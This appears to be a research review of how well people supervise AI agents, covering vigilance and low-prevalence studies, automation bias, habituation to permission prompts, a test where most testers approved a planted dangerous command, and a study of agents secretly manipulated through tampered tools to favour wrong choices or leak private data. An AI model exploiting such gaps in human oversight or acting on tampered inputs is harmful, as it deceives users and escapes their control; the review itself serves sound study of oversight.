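*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how carefully to verify the result, while the employer has more to lose from a failure. Nobody in the model is biased or misinformed, but workers who are poor at spotting the AI's errors can still rationally delegate too much and check too little, which leaves the employer worse off than before the AI arrived. A small difference in checking skill can abruptly change how a worker works, and a more capable AI can increase the number of workers who over-delegate. The paper illustrates the model with one clinician, who diagnosed 17 of 38 cases correctly alone and 15 with the AI's output, in about a third less time. A difference of two cases is too small to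 establish that the AI did harm, but it is consistent with the model, in which workers can trade accuracy for time.

The formula also treats each action separately, whereas an early mistake by an agent can spoil everything that follows. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten steps are all right is only about 60%. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules checks during a long task. When users find an error, they have to search back to the first wrong step, correct it and wait for the agent to redo the rest, so a late check can waste a lot of time. In a test with 48 people, checking at the points chosen by the model cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. The model counts only time, so it does not cover harm that cannot be undone, such as from an email sent by mistake.

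When errors spread, some checking can be worthwhile even if a single check costs more than it saves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it. The best policy in the model is to review about a fifth of actions at the assumed rate of spread, and none if errors do not spread.

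Sometimes *d* is low because of the prompt, however careful the user is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs may not be in the action. Users also have to guess *p*, and a run of harmless actions puts only an upper limit on it.

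### Attention to rare and repeated events

Experiments on attention show that *d* also depends on how long a person has been watching, how rare the errors are and how many similar messages came before.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose hand moved in regular steps and report its occasional larger jumps. They detected fewer jumps as time went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, the test lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people could not keep their attention high without making mistakes.

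Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. People may become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or they may want stronger evidence before they report one. *Beyond detection rate* argues that a detection rate alone cannot show which explanation is right. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, describes an early review of both kinds of result. In more than ten of the studies it discussed, people's ability to tell the signals apart did not decline. In a further group, mostly using one version of the clock test, it did. If a user who watches an agent's list of actions for an hour no longer notices a strange entry, a break might help. A user who notices the entry but lets it pass needs a better reason to intervene.

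People can also miss errors because they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

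A general loss of alertness explains at most part of this. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause. But *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments in which people looked for a rare target and a common one at the same time and missed the rare one more often. Mind wandering alone should have made them miss both about equally.

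The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer helped. The bursts also produced more false alarms. Using this remedy with an agent would mean planting harmful test actions among the real ones and accepting that users would refuse more good actions.

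Rarity alone would not make the check in the example worthless. If a person misses 30% of harmful actions, *d* is 0.7 and the check is worth $0.35, which is still more than it costs. The example's harmful actions are ten times rarer than Wolfe's rarest targets, but a catch rate as low as 13.6% probably has other causes as well.

One explanation may be habituation, in which people respond less to something as it recurs. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* reports a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. Brain scans also show that neural responses to security warnings weaken with repetition, as Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) describe in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. *When information security depends on font size* cites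 evidence that people can be habituated even to a warning they have never seen if it resembles ordinary notifications. People can become habituated to permission prompts in the same way, because prompts for dangerous actions look like the rest.

Two seconds of the worker's time cost about $0.03, so even a glance that catches only 13.6% of harmful actions pays for itself. But by only glancing, the user gives up the larger net benefit of a ten-second check that catches 90%, if the prompt contains enough information to make such a check possible.

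### Learning from approvals that went well

People also learn from results. Each time a user approves an action and nothing bad happens, they save time and have more reason to expect the next approval to go well. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs of this learning among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of changes written by people did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

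Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload fits this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. But the checking formula implies that a sensible reviewer would have checked less if the agents improved, because *p* would have fallen. Better code also leaves less to comment on. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality over time, so the figures fit both careless and well-calibrated reviewers.

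### Deadlines, targets and blame

Employers influence both sides of the formula. A deadline raises the cost of checking, because ten seconds spent on a prompt are taken from the work that is due. If a delay costs the worker the equivalent of $1, even a check worth $0.45 is not worthwhile. Workers judged by the number of tasks they finish get no credit for preventing an error. Blame also discourages checking when colleagues notice a delay the same day, while the harm from a careless approval is unlikely and may surface months later, when nobody remembers who approved it.

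In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. These are self-reports, and the study does not measure how many harmful actions participants let through.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary pay schemes can produce over-reliance even among people who know exactly how accurate the AI is. Suppose a correct answer earns $1, a wrong one costs $1, and working out the answer takes effort worth $0.20. Each percentage point of accuracy is then worth two cents, so working independently pays only if it raises the chance of being right by more than ten points. A person who is 85% accurate should therefore accept the answer of an AI that is 80% accurate, because the extra five points are worth only $0.10.

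The researchers then tried to correct this with bonuses. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images, and for each image participants could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. With no bonus for independent work, people accepted the AI's answer 50.5% of the time. A bonus for every correct independent answer reduced this to 13%, and a bonus offered only when the AI's confidence was low reduced it to 19.9%. Accuracy hardly changed. It was 64.3% with no bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Some participants said they chose to "solve" images just to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. Employers who pay for signs of checking may likewise get more of those signs without many better decisions.

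### Where the two accounts differ

Money does not always reduce over-reliance as the incentive account would suggest. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure details in films and gave some of them access to AI advice that was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, with nothing at stake, people were right 28% of the time without AI and 11% with it. When a correct answer earned $0.10 and a wrong one cost $0.10, accuracy with AI rose to 16%. People with AI could have avoided the penalty by choosing "I don't know", but did so for only 8% of questions. Because that option took no effort, a wish to save effort cannot explain why they rarely chose it. Most presumably believed the advice, perhaps because AI systems had given them good answers before.

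In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 participants diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated creatures with help from an imperfect AI. Those with a larger bonus at risk, who also read that the disease was life-threatening, took longer to decide but accepted more wrong advice. The sample is small, and the task may have been too hard for extra time to help anyone catch errors.

The table sets out what each account predicts for users of AI agents.

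| Question | Evolved social responses | Attention, learning and incentives | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a human-like manner matter when two agents are equally reliable? | Yes, users approve more wrong actions | No, unless it changes users' estimate of reliability or the effort of checking | Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it may raise perceived accuracy, but did not test this |
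| Do higher stakes and feedback remove the error? | Only in part | Largely, if users are able to check | Mixed: over-reliance fell in the maze experiment, fell slightly for Marcoccia and colleagues and rose for Johnson |
| Do users miss a larger share of harmful actions when these are rare? | No clear prediction | Yes | Yes in searches of images |
| Do people make the same errors with a machine that does not converse? | Fewer | About as many | People missed jumps on Mackworth's dial, but nobody compared it with an agent |
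| Does a new design for risky prompts help? | No clear prediction | Yes, until it becomes familiar | Habituation carries over to warnings that look alike |
| Do users check less when other people bear the loss? | No clear prediction | Yes | Huang and colleagues derive this from a model |

One experiment could test the first three predictions together. Every participant would supervise an agent that proposed the same kinds of action, and the error rate would differ only where the experimenters varied how rare harmful actions were. Half the participants would see a friendly agent that wrote in the first person, and half would see a plain list of actions. The experimenters would also vary the payment for catching a harmful action and whether participants learned of their mistakes. They would then count the harmful actions each group approved.

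A human-like manner might lead people to approve more actions only because it makes the agent seem more reliable, which would be consistent with the incentive account. The experimenters would therefore have to show everyone the agent's true error rate and ask them to estimate the chance of harm. If people who gave the same estimates and spent as long on each prompt still approved more harmful actions from the friendly agent, the incentive account would be incomplete. The experimenters still couldn't tell from this result whether the response came from evolution or from a lifetime of dealing with people.

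Such an experiment would need many participants, because harmful actions have to be rare to be realistic. If each participant sees only one planted harmful action, distinguishing a catch rate of 14% from one of 20% takes about 600 people in each group by the usual statistical standards.

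## Laboratory studies of people working with automation

Long before AI agents existed, researchers observed people working with automatic monitors, robots and diagnostic aids that were deliberately made to fail. The failures were frequent, so a few dozen participants were often enough to reveal an effect. Much of what experts now expect from users of agents comes from this research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on AI risks for policymakers, cites studies of aviation and monitoring as evidence that users follow automation's bad advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. In other experiments, people made the opposite mistake of rejecting a good algorithm after watching it err.

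### Monitoring a machine while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, through four half-hour sessions for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

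After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. So they could see the failures, but stopped looking for them when they had other work and the routine's behaviour never changed. The spells of low reliability may have helped in the same way as the bursts of frequent targets in Wolfe's visual searches.

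A busy user may stop checking an agent that performs about as well from day to day. Experience may not help much, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Missed problems and wrong instructions

An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the automation did not report it. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automatic aid with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

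Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions, but it failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

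| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 6.0 (by subtraction) | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

People with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. The abstract of the 1999 paper describes the unaided students as having done better, but in Skitka's figures they did better only on the events where the aid failed. Over the whole task, the aid prevented about eleven mistakes and caused about six. People would have been better off without it only if each mistake it caused was at least 1.8 times as serious as each one it prevented. This comparison is approximate, because for the six unannounced events the researchers counted any response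 as correct, even pressing the wrong button.

The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Their opinions had some influence, since students who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. But the strongest correlation (0.66) was between following wrong instructions and feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

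Skitka also tested remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Having a second person made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid, or telling students during training that they must verify them. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not affect omissions. Like the "Verify" label, permission prompts attach the same request for care to every action, whether or not it is risky.

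### A robot guide in a staged emergency

In 2016, the engineer Paul Robinette and his colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot during an apparent fire. Each of 26 participants first dealt with the robot in an ordinary task, and half of them saw it guide people badly. Minutes later, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off fire alarms. All 26 followed the robot. Robinette said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* that his team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not everyone.

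All 26 participants followed the robot, but that does not mean that nobody would refuse. If about 11% of similar people would refuse, a sample of 26 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. For the 13 participants who had seen the robot perform badly, the corresponding figure is about 21%. Every participant had a robot to follow, so the experiment did not test the headline's claim that people trust robots more than humans. Participants may also have assumed that somebody had put the robot in the building to help in emergencies. Robinette and his colleagues called their evidence preliminary.

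### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

The students in Skitka's experiments were new to the task, and trained professionals might do better. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

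| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists, and sometimes it does not protect people at all. In a study by Mosier and others, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than less experienced ones.

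The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Among the inexperienced radiologists, the error rate was about four times as high with wrong suggestions as with right ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure, which counts only cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. The paper also cites a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, in which wrong advice from clinical decision aids raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%.

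AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 mammography cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. But on 14 cases without cancer that the tool wrongly marked as suspicious, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

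If the readers had obeyed the tool, they would have cleared fewer of those healthy cases. Its low scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the tool marked three places with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at the missed cancers only slightly less, at 0.44 fixations a second, down from 0.47. Some readers may therefore have seen the cancer but wanted stronger evidence before they reported it, as can happen in vigilance experiments. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that errors that look like over-reliance have several causes, and that training and changes in procedure do not address them all.

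### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Robinette's participants followed a robot they had seen fail. By contrast, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it. The title refers to the tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better.

In their first study, 361 people predicted how well business students had done on their course, using facts from the students' applications. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.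 People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions.

Dietvorst and his colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 people. In two of them, participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. In every test, people were less willing to choose the model after seeing it perform. Those who saw both the model and a human predict were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

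Mistakes damaged confidence in the model more than confidence in a human. In all four studies that made the comparison, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it. Seeing a human's results significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of them. People who were equally confident in both mostly chose the human.

However, the model's mistakes were large and obvious. A bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10 means that only about 18% of its predictions fell within five percentiles of the truth. The model did better than the participants, but nobody could do the task well. An agent that handles 95 messages in 100 correctly makes far fewer mistakes, and the experiments do not show how people would respond to a single visible mistake after a long run of successes.

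Giving people some control over an algorithm may reduce their aversion to it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A user who can edit an agent's drafts may similarly keep using the agent after it produces a bad one.

### Preferring advice from an algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had produced the number by averaging other people's guesses.

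Logg and her colleagues measured the influence of advice as

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Reliance on advice is scored from 0, if a person ignores the advice, to 1, if they adopt it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 on the algorithm's advice but only to 154 on other people's. The difference also appeared when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When the researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, they expected people to prefer human advice.

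These participants still used too little of the advice. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was nearly perfect, but people moved less than halfway towards it even when they thought it came from an algorithm. "Algorithm appreciation" therefore means that people discount advice from an algorithm less than advice from other people, but they can still rely on it too little.

### How people can show both aversion and appreciation

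The two sets of experiments found mostly similar results for people who had not yet seen an algorithm err. In Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, participants chose the model more often than the human. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, when it was about the effect of seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

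People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In most of their experiments, Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with advice from other people, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked people to choose between a model and themselves. People generally overrate their own judgement, so someone who rejects an algorithm may just be overconfident. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people and the airline task, without showing anyone past results. Participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was a stranger's. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

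Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* mentions another suggestion, that people prefer algorithms when deciding for others and humans when deciding for themselves. This doesn't fit the weight experiment well, because participants there were guessing for themselves, with a chance at a bonus. Preferences also differ between individuals. In *In Praise of Computation*, people split about equally when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many did not.

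None of this explains why Skitka's students kept following an aid that they thought was wrong almost a fifth of the time. The most likely reason is that the experiments made different demands on people. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people every error next to the correct answer, then asked them to make one deliberate choice that took no effort either way. Skitka's students had to notice each error themselves while steering, and had to check a gauge before they could reject a wrong instruction. Robinette's participants had smoke around them and little time to think. People seem to abandon automation when its errors are obvious and doing without it is easy, and to follow it when errors are hard to notice or checking takes effort.

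A user could therefore make both mistakes with the same agent. They might not notice that it had archived several important messages, then stop using it after one embarrassing reply, even if it still sorted mail better than they did.

### More automation, and what happens when it fails

Agents do more of a task than most of the systems in these experiments. Engineers describe the degree of automation partly by the stages of work that a machine takes over. In handling email, for example, the stages could be highlighting urgent messages, working out what each sender wants, choosing a reply, and sending it. Automation also increases within a stage when the machine leaves less to the person, for instance by offering one reply instead of five.

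Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis in which Linda Onnasch and her colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked, and to worsen it when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand. Onnasch's team measured this with a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance improved with every increase in automation, −1 if it worsened with every increase, and 0 if there was no consistent direction. The average was +0.51 across 16 experiments for performance with working automation, and −0.34 across nine experiments for performance after a failure.

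The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only gathered or interpreted information with automation that also chose what to do. The correlations were +0.68 while the system worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 figure is weak support for the lesson engineers often draw, that people should keep some part in choosing actions. These correlations also describe how consistent an effect is, not how large it is.

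An agent that chooses and sends replies is well beyond the point where the danger seemed to grow. But in these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and someone had to take over, as when an agent goes offline and the user has to sort the inbox. An agent that sends a plausible but wrong reply keeps running, and the user may not know that anything needs attention. Onnasch's team also examined how well people kept track of the situation, including whether they noticed wrong advice. This tended to worsen with more automation (−0.29 across 11 experiments), but the results conflicted, with a decline in five experiments, no change in four and an improvement in two.

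Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not. Research on driving is also inconsistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found that partial automation gave drivers an unsuitable mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving.

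### Whether people and AI do better together

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision would be an obvious safeguard if people could reliably tell good output from bad. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

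When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments in which the AI was equally accurate at every task.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

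Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If that is right, human approval will add least where the agent is more capable than its user, which is also where people have most reason to delegate. However, the experiments measured performance on set tasks, not whether a person would stop a rare disaster or a correct action that the agent had no authority to take.

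People may also have performed worse than they could because of how the experiments combined them with AI. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Another method is to combine judgements that people and AI have made independently. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which such combinations were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. People can therefore contribute something the AI lacks, but they may lose it when they see the AI's answer first. A user could form an opinion before reading an agent's proposal for one important decision, but could hardly do so for hundreds of small actions.

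In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants seldom had a chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback. With feedback, combinations of human and AI tended to do slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (by 0.12), and without it slightly worse (by 0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

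The contrast was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31 and explanations with feedback with a gain of 0.30, although the uncertainty range for the gain included zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Even if feedback helps, users of agents often get little of it. Someone whose agent archives an important invoice may learn of the mistake months later or never.

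### Frequent failures and dependable gauges

Failures were far more common in these experiments than they would be in automation that people use every day. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12 of 100 events. Nearly a third of the later suggestions to the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were wrong, and Chen's team chose cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of 60. Realistic rates would have been impractical, because if Skitka's aid had failed to announce one event in 1,000, a student would have needed about 67 hours to encounter six such failures.

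People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They would meet far fewer failures in everyday use than in the laboratory, so they would probably catch a smaller share of them. A laboratory figure, such as the 41% of unannounced events missed in Skitka's study, therefore cannot be used to predict how many accidents to expect from a reliable agent, even if the same tendency is at work.

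The participants also had little to lose. Skitka's students received course credit, the radiologists' ratings affected no patient, and the bonuses in the forecasting studies were at most ten dollars. Someone whose job depends on the outcome might check more carefully, but the bonus experiments in the previous section do not show that higher stakes reliably help. In Robinette's staged fire, which came closest to real danger, everyone followed the robot.

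Checking the automation was easier in Skitka's task than it is when supervising an agent. The students had gauges that they knew were always right, and each event had one correct response. Someone checking an agent's work may have only the agent's own report to rely on and may have to choose between several acceptable replies. Students who followed wrong instructions despite having a reliable gauge on the same screen would be unlikely to do better without one.

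## Experiments on handing over and approving an agent's actions

When a coding agent asks for permission to run a command, the programmer supervising it has to judge from the command's text whether to allow it, with no reliable indicator beside the prompt to help. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people do this.

### One dangerous command in a session

Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier in auto mode, which checks commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

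Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table can be found by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught about 5% of those the classifier missed. A person who saw only the few commands that a classifier flagged as doubtful might check them more carefully, but the study did not test this.

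Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts in ordinary work, so by that stage the testers may have been barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. Either habituation or learning from approvals that went well would produce this decline. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how the researchers chose when to swap in the dangerous command, and if the timing was not random, the late group may have contained more people who had been clicking quickly from the start.

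The testers also had little to lose. The loss *L* in the checking formula was close to zero for them, because the project was not theirs and they could assume that any damage would stay inside the test environment. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the planted command was easier to recognise than many real ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and 31 of them involved prompts that gave users too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on their files. The rate at which developers stop dangerous commands on their own machines could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

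Catch rates also leave out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its classifier would have blocked in these sessions, or how many the testers refused, so the study does not show how well either could tell safe commands from dangerous ones.

Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default, and claimed in the same announcement that business customers who adopt the mode produce about 25% more finished code changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) had already argued that frequent prompts lead to "approval fatigue". Willison reports that Cat Wu of Anthropic said at a public event, weeks before the figures came out, that for the main categories of attack the risks were "far lower than the average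 human reviewer". Anthropic's interest doesn't make the count of 143 refusals wrong, but it is a reason for an outside team to repeat the test with its own commands and report the false alarms. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally.

People do much better when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed one threat in three, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and the players had chosen to play and knew what they were looking for. Some also caught threats by blocking almost everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more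 than a fifth of the safe commands.

The game and the Anthropic study differ in too many ways to explain the gap between their results precisely. Still, players' success at spotting destructive commands suggests that many of the testers who approved such a command could have recognised it if they had been looking for it. Similarly, participants in Parasuraman's flight simulation caught the automation's failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task.

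### An agent that an outsider has manipulated

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people would notice that an outsider had secretly manipulated their agent when its work still looked normal. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI every day or frequently. Each person completed three of nine tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate, comparing taxi fares or answering email. In every task, someone had tampered with the information or tools the agent relied on, so it might favour the wrong candidate, overstate a competitor's fare or give away private information.

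Participants received one of three warnings: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. The researchers later asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

The abstract states that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, but the paper contains several other figures.

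| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 8.6% | Noticed something, with the opening notice |
| 20.0% | Noticed something, with the constant reminder |
| 25.0% | Noticed something, with the interrupting alert |
| 14.1% | Noticed something, all three groups together |
| 2.7% | Correctly described the problem, with the opening notice |
| 85 of 303 (28%) | People listed as having perceived an attack |

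The 8.6% figure therefore applies only to the group with the weakest warning. The 2.7% figure comes from a stricter measure for the same group, although it is labelled a rate of perception in one passage.

The 8.6% also seems to be a share of tasks, not of people. According to the results, the group with the opening notice had 183 people, and no whole number of them gives 8.6%. If each person did three tasks, 47 of the group's 549 tasks would give that figure. Similarly, 14.1% matches 128 of all 909 tasks, but no whole number of the 303 participants. The 85 people are then probably those who noticed something in at least one task. On this reading, more than a quarter of participants became suspicious at some point, though few could say what was wrong.

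Two features of the study make its figures less certain. The methods section reports randomly assigned groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the groups in the tables were not randomly assigned, differences between them might not be due to the warnings. Also, every participant worked with a manipulated agent, so there is no way to know how many people would have answered "unsure" when nothing was wrong.

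### Whether expertise protects people

Participants with advanced technical experience noticed slightly less than others. With the opening notice, they noticed something in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. In one coding task they noticed nothing, while other participants noticed something 8.1% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that experts used their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output and assumed the agent had produced it honestly.

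The overall gap of 2.8 percentage points is small enough to be chance. The difference by education was clearer: people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for people with less education. These results are a reason not to assume that experts are safe, but weak evidence that expertise makes people more vulnerable. In Dratsch's study, experience partly protected radiologists against wrong suggestions, perhaps because the error was in the image they had trained to read.

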